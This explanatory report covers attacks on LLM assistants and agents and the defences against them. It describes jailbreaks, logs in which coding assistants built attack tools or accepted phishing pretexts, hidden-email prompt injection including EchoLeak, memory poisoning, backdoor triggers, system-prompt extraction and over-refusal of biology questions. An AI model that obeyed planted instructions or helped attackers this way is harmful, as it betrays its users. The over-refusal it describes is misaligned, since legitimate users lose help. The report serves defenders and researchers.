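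Three days after the release, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the breach was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. A new classifier blocks this one technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

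The dispute also showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort a working attack takes, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that only reproduces what a free scanner can do scores 0, however cleverly it gets past the filter.

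A wide safety margin can block ordinary users' harmless questions. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related transfers to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for cyber security in Fable 5.1, though with fewer wrong refusals than Fable 5 had at launch. Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps safeguards for both biology and cyber security.

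### What real attackers typed

Laboratory studies concentrate on ingenious attacks because those break strong filters. Cisco Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (August 2026) is based on prompt logs that attackers left behind on computers running coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in them. Usually the attacker just claimed to have permission, for instance by saying that he owned the target or that the work was part of a security competition or a bug bounty (a reward for reporting flaws).

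A man with little programming knowledge, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, told a model that he was testing his home network's protection against floods of traffic. The model built the tool he wanted. It began to object only after further rounds of changes, probably because so many machines were connecting to the tool, and by then he had a basic working version.

In another case, a man wanted to send "account update" emails to tens of millions of people who did not appear to have accounts with his company. The model first flagged the plan as close to phishing, but reversed its judgement when he replied that the recipients were former users. It also invented an innocent explanation for database names that pointed to other companies' customers.

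Other attackers changed the setting in which the model worked. One saved a note in the assistant's long-term memory that all targets were approved, so he would not have to repeat the claim in each session. The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus split their intrusions among more than a dozen agents and gave each a narrow, neutrally worded task. No single request looked like an attack, and Cisco Talos found little or no sign that any model refused one. The operators used the toolkit to compromise a series of victims, mainly in Southeast Asia.

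Talos concludes that the guardrails gave little protection, though some of its cases are more favourable. Several models required proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems, and one cited the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram. When it kept refusing, he switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly, so the refusals delayed him but did not protect his victims.

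The logs can't give an attack success rate, because Talos does not count how many harmful requests the models refused. They also come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and more skilled attackers may use encoding that Talos never saw. Talos could not tell whether some of the bug hunters' work was authorised.

The laboratory tests and the logs mostly concern different problems. Anthropic's red-teamers wanted answers about weapons, which a classifier can treat as forbidden no matter who asks. The attackers in Talos's logs wanted help with tasks that security professionals do every day, and the only difference may be whether the owner gave permission. A better cipher detector would have stopped almost none of these attackers. Checking customers' identity and authorisation, and examining related requests together, would address what they did.

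### What NIST recommends

In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues suggest defences against jailbreaks at several stages. During training, developers can teach the model to refuse and include known attacks among the examples. Before release, they can combine automated tests with expert red teaming and bug bounties, although the taxonomy warns that such tests may miss what an attacker with more time, money or luck would find. Once the system is in use, operators can add cautionary instructions to the prompt, run separate detectors on inputs and outputs, and log activity so that they can ban malicious users and fix the weaknesses they exploited.

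Vassilev and colleagues recommend detectors as one layer among several, because attackers can fool detectors too, and a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues offer some evidence on the second risk. Their probe and separate classifier tended to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. An operator may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of detector than from adding another copy of the first. Even a good combination needs retesting with adaptive attacks, and NIST has published a proof that fixed guardrails have limits.

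NIST leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation, so the bank has to set its own limits for successful attacks and wrong refusals. It also has to find out which subjects its supplier's filters cover. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. The company says only that separate classifiers block some of the activities on its out-of-scope list. A bank that wants to stop its assistant from writing phishing emails would have to test whether the supplier's filters block them, and might need to add its own filter.

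## Instructions hidden in documents, web pages and tool results

A filter that stops the bank's customers from asking for phishing emails would not stop the one-cent payment fraud, because the customer typed an ordinary question and the hostile text arrived with her payment records. Emails, web pages, shared documents, tool results and any other material an assistant reads for someone can contain such text.

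### One email, five permissions

An accounts manager at a small building firm has an AI assistant that can search her mailbox and files and send email for her. A stranger emails her what looks like a supplier's price list. He has hidden a paragraph in a part of the message that her mail program doesn't display, so she never sees it. The paragraph is a request, phrased like routine office business, to send the firm's recent invoices to an outside address. That afternoon she asks the assistant to summarise the day's email. The assistant reads the hidden paragraph, finds the invoices, emails them to the stranger and gives her a good summary.

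Five parts of the system allowed the theft, and any one of them could have stopped it by refusing. The mail server accepted a message from an unknown sender, as most businesses want it to. The search software put that message in the context window. The model followed the paragraph as if the manager had written it. The file tool then opened the invoices, although her request had nothing to do with them, and the email tool sent them to an address she had never mentioned. The model's refusal is the least dependable because it depends on a prediction about text, while the other four parts can apply a fixed rule every time.

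The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reduces the conditions to three, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The third can be hard to spot. For example, a model may add a picture to its reply and write private data into the picture's web address. The user's browser then requests the picture automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server. The firm's invoices could therefore leak even if it removed the email tool.

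### Why the user is the victim

The accounts manager wants only a summary, whereas a user attempting a jailbreak wants the forbidden result. The stranger uses her permissions to steal her firm's invoices. An input classifier will find nothing wrong with her message, and the log will record her account sending the files. She also has good reason to trust the reply, since she asked for it. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that make a chatbot summarise a source wrongly, leave out certain sources or recommend a fraudulent product, often too subtly for the user to notice. In one demonstration, researchers planted instructions for a model to persuade the user to reveal a name, which the model then leaked.

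If the assistant had no tools, the stranger could still have spoiled the summary but could not have reached the invoices. NCSC technical director David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. With an email tool, that includes forwarding the hostile message to everyone in the manager's address book, whose assistants may then forward it too. With a tool that runs code, it may include anything the computer allows.

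The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts requests by how much they leave open. A user might name both the action and its details ("pay $400 to this account"), name the action but leave the details to a document ("pay the attached bill"), or leave even the action to the document ("do what the supplier's email says"). Attacks succeeded much more often on requests that left the action open. People tend to use assistants to avoid spelling everything out, so the riskier requests are also the more typical ones.

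### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mailboxes, files and chat history. The attack worked if the victim later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, even if the victim had not opened it or clicked on anything. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past each safeguard.

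| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep hostile instructions away from the model | The email read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned AI |
| Link filter on replies | Remove links to outside sites | It missed some of the ways of writing a link or picture |
| Browser rule on pictures | Load pictures only from approved addresses | An approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request |
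| Naming of sources | Show the user which documents Copilot used | The email contained an instruction not to mention it |

Microsoft could patch each of these failures separately, but Ravia argues that the underlying cause was that text from outside the organisation had directed the model to data inside it. This breaks the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system should have only the access its task requires. He calls this a "scope violation" and expects to find it in other assistants that retrieve documents. His company sells a guardrail against it and so has an interest in that forecast, but the reasoning applies to any system that puts outside text and private files in the same context window.

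TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May 2025, and customers did not have to do anything. Aim published the attack in June. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the relevant kinds of links and pictures from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's work. Stripping the links and pictures closes the route that Aim found. Excluding outside messages addresses the cause, but Copilot may then miss a customer's email that the employee needed.

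Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from a production system, though the only known thefts were researchers' demonstrations. Willison had already seen related attacks in a dozen products, but EchoLeak went further because it could steal data without the user clicking anything.

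### Helping the model to ignore planted text

Developers can mark untrusted text, for instance by putting special delimiters around every tool result and telling the model to treat the text between them as data. Researchers call this spotlighting. A related method repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the planted text is not the last thing the model reads. Both methods require few resources and work with any model.

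Much of the evidence on such defences comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that places an agent in simulated workplaces with 70 tools, 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports how often an agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still finished the user's task while under attack:

| Defence | All tasks | Banking | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
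| None | 60.9% | 78.2% | 50.2% |
| Marking untrusted text | 66.2% | 82.2% | 58.9% |
| Repeating the user's request | 69.9% | 81.0% | 76.5% |
| Injection detector | 32.0% | 34.5% | 32.6% |

Marking and repetition helped the agent stay on its task, but the detector cut completed tasks by nearly half. These figures measure only whether the agent finished the user's task, and it may have carried out the attacker's as well. They also understate what a good agent could do, because the planted text sometimes overwrites information the task needs. In one test, the agent has to pay a bill after the injection has overwritten the payment details.

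*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that marking and repetition gave weak security on harder tasks. Its 60 tasks take about seven steps each, compared with three or four in AgentDojo. The researchers used a standard attack text that they had not adapted to either defence, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

Developers can also train the model to rank its sources of instruction, with the operator's system prompt first, the user second, and text from documents and tools last. They show it examples in which a lower source contradicts a higher one and reward it for following the higher one. The model then needs no extra filter when it runs. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested training of this general kind on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. On the easiest tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.9%, and the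 share of users' tasks the model completed under attack rose from 24.9% to 31.8%. A further round of training, on pairs of better and worse replies, cut the attack success rate to zero, but task completion fell to 28.2%.

Security and usefulness therefore need not conflict, though this is weak evidence for a business. Even after training, the model failed at about two thirds of the easiest tasks, and a model that struggles to do what the user wants will often struggle to do what the attacker wants. The attacks were also fixed, so the zero means only that none of those attacks worked. A learned ranking is only a tendency, so an attacker can search for wording that overcomes it.

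A detector is a separate model that reads each document or tool result and blocks or cleans anything that looks like an injection. It can protect a model that the operator cannot retrain. But a hostile instruction may look much like an ordinary one, as EchoLeak's email did. Legitimate text also contains instructions, such as a checkout page's prompt to log in or a colleague's emailed request. AgentDyn includes helpful instructions like these in every task, and two detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, blocked so many of them that the agent completed almost no tasks.

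The results for PIGuard also show how much a fixed test can overstate a defence's effectiveness. PIGuard stopped all of the benchmark's standard attacks on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues then had another LLM rewrite the planted text repeatedly, and the attack success rate rose to 28.0%. Their simulated attacker never saw the model or the defence and learned only whether each attempt had worked. Anyone who can post a hotel review and pay for access to a strong model could try the same attack.

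David C is especially wary of blocking known phrases, since attackers can reword them in endless ways. He advises buyers to distrust any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their products reduce it. Reducing it still has some value, because an attacker who must make many attempts leaves traces. He recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool requests, and investigating failed requests, which may come from someone still refining an attack.

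### Limiting what a misled model can do

The building firm could instead assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's text, and restrict what it can do next. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule the assistant could summarise the stranger's email but not open the invoices, because the stranger may not open them either. The drawback is that the manager could no longer ask the assistant whether the prices in a new supplier's email are lower than those in her files.

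Finer permissions take away less of what an assistant can do. Progent, a system that sets rules for each tool and updates them as the agent works, could let the assistant read invoices but send email only to existing contacts. Ma and colleagues compared five defences that had kept the success rates of standard attacks near zero on the GPT-4o-mini agent. Only Progent still worked under the adaptive attack. On AgentDyn, however, it made the agent much less useful, because Li and colleagues gave the agent about 33 tools for an average task, and it is hard to write accurate rules for so many. Progent's approach may therefore be much more practical for a firm whose assistant has four tools than for one whose assistant has forty.

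The software can also ask the user to confirm an action before carrying it out. The accounts manager would probably have refused to send her invoices to a stranger if the request had shown her the real recipient and attachments rather than the model's description of them. Confirmation suits rare and serious actions such as payments, because people who are asked about every step stop reading and approve everything. It also covers only what the designers regard as an action. Copilot could not send email by itself. In EchoLeak, the data left when the browser loaded a picture, and few designers would think to ask for confirmation before that.

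### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out a stricter principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, the design should make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so it proposes agents that do less. An assistant that sorts email into six folders, for example, can put a hostile message in the wrong folder but cannot send anything.

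CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to preserve more of the agent's abilities. Suppose the accounts manager asks the assistant to send her colleague Ana the delivery date from a supplier's email. One model, which sees her request but not the email, writes a short program to find the email, extract the date and send it to Ana. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, the software checks that record against the firm's rules, such as a ban on sending anything from the payroll folder to an outside address.

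A hostile paragraph in the supplier's email cannot add a step, because the program already exists when the second model reads the paragraph. It also cannot replace Ana with someone else, because her name came from the manager. It can still make the second model return the wrong date. If the manager had asked the assistant to reply to whatever address the email gave, the recipient would come from untrusted text, and the firm's rules would determine whether the assistant could send the reply.

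These checks depend on where data came from, not how it is worded, so rewording an attack does not help it get past them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which restricts a program's general permissions. If a sandboxed agent is allowed to send email, an attacker can have it send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of the programming language Python, and the paper finds that some Python features make it hard to work out in advance where information will flow. The paper suggests using a language designed for that purpose instead.

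CaMeL stopped nearly every attack on AgentDojo while the agent remained useful. But the agent could plan most of those tasks from the user's request alone; Li and colleagues count only 6 of the 97 that require a new plan partway through. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require one, and on those CaMeL's usefulness fell sharply, as did that of Tool Filter and DRIFT, two other defences that depend on an initial plan. A shopping agent that finds an item out of stock, for example, has to choose again, and a fixed program may have no step for that. CaMeL therefore suits routine work, such as paying approved bills, better than tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds.

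Later work covers assistants that keep information between requests. An assistant may save a note containing a stranger's text and read it again days later for a different request. If the software has no record of where the note came from, the text looks trustworthy. *SPA* (August 2026) extends the combination of an early plan and tracked data across several requests, and tests it on a version of AgentDojo in which later requests reuse earlier results.

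Most of the figures above come from models released in 2024. Newer models may resist planted text better, but they can also carry out an attacker's instructions more competently. US government tests and studies of many models give more current figures on how often these attacks succeed.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection holds

CaMeL looks much like the remedy for SQL injection, which is a command with a blank for the visitor's text. In CaMeL, the program is the command, and the delivery date fills the blank. Developers can therefore still learn from the SQL remedy when securing the point where software carries out tool requests.

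David C nevertheless calls the comparison dangerous. He has noticed that many web security specialists see prompt injection as a familiar problem, and he worries that they will expect a familiar fix. His example is a recruiter's system that asks an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. The system has to read the CV to score it, and the model does not keep the CV's text separate from its instructions. CaMeL would not help much. It could prevent the candidate's sentence from triggering an email, but the score would still come from a model that has read the sentence.

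The tests on agents also point to a difference that David C does not discuss. A database should never execute a visitor's name, but users often want an assistant to act on what a document says. If the accounts manager tells it to follow the supplier's new ordering procedure, she wants it to follow the instructions in the supplier's email. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would need a way to decide which of a document's instructions she would approve of.

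He also cites the history of SQL injection as a warning. Attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites relied on databases and few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the flaw rare. Companies are now adding LLMs to most kinds of software, and if they don't plan for prompt injection, he expects a similar wave of breaches. This time there may be no complete fix. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that an LLM may be the wrong tool.

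### What NIST advises

Besides source ranking, detection, filtering and marking, Vassilev and colleagues suggest training a model for one narrow task and teaching users and designers about the risk. Because no current measure stops every attack technique, they also suggest dividing the work among models with different permissions, or letting models reach untrusted text only through well-defined interfaces. CaMeL does both, but NIST's report, which came out the same month, does not cover it.

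NIST's advice agrees with the NCSC's on substance but is milder in tone. The NCSC's David C wants designers to put fixed, non-LLM safeguards ahead of attempts to keep malicious text out. NIST says only that designers "may" build on the assumption that attacks will get through, and places that advice after the training methods and filters. The results from AutoDojo and AgentDyn support putting the fixed safeguards first for any assistant that can spend money or send data out. The final version of NIST's draft on agents may say more about which design suits which agent.

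NIST's advice on comparing defences is more useful to a buyer. Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring security and performance together and plotting each defence on both scales. A buyer can rule out any defence that scores worse on both than an alternative. Choosing among the rest takes judgement, because one may stop more attacks while another completes more tasks. The building firm might accept CaMeL's rigidity for an assistant that pays suppliers, and choose simple marking for one that summarises trade newsletters and has no access to private data.

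## Poisoned data and the extraction of private information

Poisoning can last much longer than the attack on the building firm, where the hidden paragraph could do no more harm once someone deleted the email. This is because poisoning changes what the model has learned or what its operator treats as reference material. Private information can also leak from the training data, the document store or the model itself.

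A hospital's assistant could be vulnerable to both data poisoning and the extraction of private information. Suppose the hospital downloads an open model, fine-tunes it on letters nurses have written to patients, and connects it to a collection of medicine leaflets. An attacker might tamper with the letters, the leaflets, the model file or the web pages the developer used to train the model. The attacker might also try to make the assistant reveal a letter written to a patient.

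### Where an attacker can tamper

Developers of large models collect text from so many websites that nobody can read it all. Some start from a published dataset that lists web addresses but doesn't include the pages themselves. If the owner of an address lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and put up a different page, and anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's page. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), a guidance sheet written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain, calls this split-view poisoning. In many cases an attacker could buy enough addresses to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and for one dataset as little as $60.

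The sheet also warns of frontrunning poisoning. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month, at predictable times. An attacker can change a page shortly before it is copied, and the error stays in the copy even if volunteers later correct the live page. Researchers estimated that this could affect up to 6.5% of Wikipedia.

Many attackers want to plant a backdoor. They pair a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, with the behaviour they want, and the model learns the pairing during training. It then behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe triggers that work as a universal jailbreak. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably never type it, so good results in ordinary tests are weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

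An attacker can also publish a finished model that already contains a backdoor. A malware scanner may find hostile code packaged with the model, but a backdoor is spread across weights that look ordinary. In research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training. The hospital therefore cannot count on its own fine-tuning to remove one.

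Poisoning the leaflet store does not involve training the model. The attacker writes a page that matches a common question closely enough for the search software to select it, and includes a wrong answer for the model to rely on, such as twice the correct dose. Vassilev and colleagues mention a technique called Phantom, in which a single poisoned document can serve several different goals. They class this as indirect prompt injection, but a false leaflet need not contain any instructions. CaMeL, which stops a document's text from triggering actions it shouldn't, would still let the assistant pass on the wrong dose, because the assistant is meant to answer from the leaflets.

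Vassilev and colleagues list only a few real cases of poisoning, which they consider difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after less than a day of contact with Twitter users. Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify a family of ransomware. All these systems kept learning from what outsiders sent them. The hospital would create the same vulnerability if it retrained its assistant every week on patients' messages.

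### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The joint team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. They trained 72 models in total, counting repeats and variations in the amount of clean text.

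Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger. To check, the researchers compared the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is low for fluent prose and very high for gibberish. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

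The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The shares below are based on the study's average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document and about 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
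| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have to supply about 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which one person could post on a small website.

However, the behaviour tested was narrow, since gibberish can interrupt a service but cannot leak a patient's letter. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it before a model had learned to follow instructions. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic training to turn a raw model into an assistant, and leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The result is strong evidence that extra clean text does not dilute this kind of backdoor, but much weaker evidence that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial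 chatbot.

In another experiment, closer to a real danger, the researchers fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the message contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model kept refusing and did about as well as before on standard tests. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the hospital, this means thousands of good letters might not neutralise a batch of bad ones from a dishonest employee.

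In a further test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text after the poisoning did slowly weaken the effect. The rate of weakening varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, and they had too few cases to explain why.

### Records, signatures, filters and write access

A provenance record logs where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. NSA recommends a signed log that people can add to but not delete from. If a hospital's assistant starts giving a wrong dose, the hospital can trace the leaflet containing the error to its supplier and check everything else from that supplier. The record mostly helps after someone has noticed a problem, and a record of a reputable source is falsely reassuring if an attacker has compromised that source.

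The hospital can detect tampering sooner by using cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from files. In practice, any change to a file changes its hash. If a dataset's publisher lists the hash of every page, a downloader can discard pages that no longer match, including those on addresses an attacker has bought. The check also discards pages with harmless edits, such as spelling corrections, and it misses any page that was already bad when the publisher computed the hash. It can't be used on text gathered by crawling the open web, because there is no trusted original to compare with.

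A digital signature adds proof of who approved a file. NSA's sheet recommends that people who revise a dataset sign their changes, using signature standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A valid signature on a model file shows that it is the file its publisher released, but does not show whether the publisher put a backdoor in the model or unknowingly trained it on poisoned web pages.

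Filters look at the content instead and can remove text that is statistically odd. They would probably have caught the documents in the study by Souly and colleagues, which were full of random tokens, but a careful attacker would write fluent text. Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned samples in a large body of text may be very difficult, and NSA calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor". One method in the NSA sheet is to trust a claim only if it appears on many different websites, which forces an attacker to poison many of them but also discards accurate information that only one specialist site publishes.

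The same sheet recommends adding more clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. This advice, from May 2025, seems to conflict with the results that Souly and colleagues published in October. The advice makes more sense for false facts, the subject of that part of the sheet, because a thousand correct pages about a medicine may outweigh a few wrong ones. Clean text does little to counter a backdoor, since hardly any of it contains the trigger.

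Restricting write access is probably the most useful measure for the leaflet store. The hospital could let only two pharmacists publish leaflets, require each to approve the other's changes, and give the assistant no permission to edit the store. An outsider would then have to steal both accounts or deceive both pharmacists. The restriction would not prevent errors in material the pharmacists import in good faith, or protect the base model, whose training data the hospital never controlled.

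Monitoring a deployed system can also miss a backdoor. NSA suggests that gradual changes in a system's accuracy usually come from data drift, in which real inputs slowly diverge from the training data, while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attack. A backdoor may cause neither kind of change, because the model's accuracy stays normal until someone uses the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues mention early work on finding backdoors inside a model and on detecting triggers as they arrive. They also suggest treating the model as an untrusted component, which for the hospital again means limiting what the assistant can do.

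### Text the model has memorised

An LLM sometimes memorizes passages of its training text and can reproduce them word for word. An attacker exploits this by giving the model the beginning of a passage, such as half of a nurse's letter to a patient, which the model may then complete. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers recovered email addresses from certain models at rates above 8%, though the models sometimes attributed them to the wrong people. Other researchers extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles by supplying one sentence and feeding each continuation back to the model.

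The more an attacker already knows, the more they can extract, and larger models tend to memorise more. Access to a fine-tuning service can also increase the risk, because attackers have used one to extract personal details from a model's earlier training.

A developer can measure the risk by planting canaries, invented and easily recognised strings such as a fake patient number, in the training data and seeing how readily the trained model produces them. The hospital could also replace patients' names and addresses with made-up ones before fine-tuning, a technique NSA recommends and calls data masking. Its effectiveness depends on how well software or people find the identifying details. A letter about the only local firefighter with a rare disease may identify him without giving his name.

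NSA's sheet also advises removing duplicate and near-duplicate text, mainly to make models more accurate. This helps privacy too, because models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. But developers cannot simply eliminate memorisation through training. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a model had to memorise some of its training data to come close to the best possible accuracy.

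If a patient later asks the hospital to remove her letter, deleting the file will not remove what the model learned from it. The hospital could retrain the model without the letter, which is reliable but expensive. Approximate "unlearning" methods adjust the existing model at lower cost, but researchers have extracted supposedly unlearned data from the adjusted models.

### Whether a person's record was in the data

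Sometimes the attacker already has the record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. If the hospital had fine-tuned its assistant only on letters to patients with one rare disease, proof that a letter was in the training data would reveal the diagnosis. This is called membership inference. A simple version uses the model's loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, the average loss is

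$$L(x)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\,(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the model's probability for each token. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the attacker guesses that *x* was in the data if *L*(*x*) falls below a threshold, such as the average loss on known training examples.

The guess can easily be wrong. A standard appointment letter will have a low loss even if the model never saw it, because it resembles thousands of others. In more elaborate attacks, the attacker therefore trains "shadow" models on similar data, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. This can require thousands of models, though Vassilev and colleagues describe versions that need less computation. Most of the published attacks target classifiers, so their success rates may not carry over to a chatbot. The basic test also needs token probabilities,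 which an operator can withhold.

Membership inference makes extraction more effective. An attacker can have a model write thousands of plausible letters, then use the test to select those most likely to be real.

### System prompts and other people's records

A user may be able to make the model repeat its system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small, fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. A competitor might want a prompt that took months to write, and an attacker might want to learn the assistant's rules before trying to bypass them.

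An operator can compare each reply with the system prompt and block any that repeat a distinctive phrase or too many sequences of words from it. A user can try to get around this check by asking for a translation or summary of the prompt, and Vassilev and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously proved that such defences work. It is safer to write the prompt as if users will read it, and to keep passwords and keys out of it.

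Retrieved records carry a greater risk. If the hospital's assistant searches every patient's file to answer a question about one of them, the context window may contain details about someone else, and a user can sometimes get these by asking. The model may not follow an instruction never to reveal them, because that instruction is only more text in the same window. The search software should instead check who is asking and fetch only the files that person is allowed to see, so that the model never receives the others.

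That check cannot protect the letters used for fine-tuning, because their contents are now part of the weights, which are used for every patient. NSA's sheet recommends that organisations generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input data. If that rule were also applied to training data, the hospital could not offer patients a model fine-tuned on confidential letters. The hospital could instead fine-tune on invented examples and keep real records in the access-controlled store, but the model would then reflect its nurses' writing less closely.

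### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can send a model a large number of questions and train its own model on the replies. The copy has different weights but may pick up many of the original's abilities. AI developers call the general technique distillation and often use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. NIST's taxonomy defines model extraction as using queries to learn about a model's design or weights.

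Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that extracting an exact copy of a model is impossible, and that even reproducing its behaviour exactly is computationally prohibitive in the worst case. This gives developers little protection, since a competitor may be satisfied with a copy that answers most customers' questions well. Researchers have also used ordinary queries to recover some internal details of commercial LLMs, including one layer of weights, up to certain symmetries. An attacker who knows more about a model can develop stronger attacks on it.

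Operators can limit the number of queries, withhold token probabilities and monitor for suspicious use. A competitor can respond by spreading its queries over many accounts. Honest customers with heavy workloads may also run into the limits. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around these measures.

### Differential privacy

Masking and filters deal with the private details that someone thought to look for. Differential privacy instead limits the effect that any single record can have on the result, whatever the record contains. Take a randomised training procedure *M* and two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

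$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. The parameter *ε* (epsilon), called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely any result can become because of one record. The second parameter, *δ*, allows a small probability of an accidental leak, and in the original "pure" definition it is zero.

Suppose an attacker has a test for whether a patient's letter was in the hospital's training data, and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 10% of models trained without the letter. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0, it can give a positive result for at most about 11% of models trained with the letter, because 10% × *e*^0.1 ≈ 11%. The attacker then learns almost nothing from a positive result. With *ε* = 1 the limit rises to 27%, and with *ε* = 2 to 74%.

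This protection makes the hospital's results less accurate, which is easiest to see in a published count, such as the number of patients with a rare disease. One patient can change the count by at most one, and a standard method hides that change by adding random noise with an average size of 1/*ε*. If the true number is 40 and *ε* = 0.1, the average error is 10 patients, or a quarter of the total.

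| *ε* | Most that one record can multiply a result's probability | Highest rate of positive tests with the letter included | Average error in a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 11% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 27% | 1 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 74% | 0.5 |
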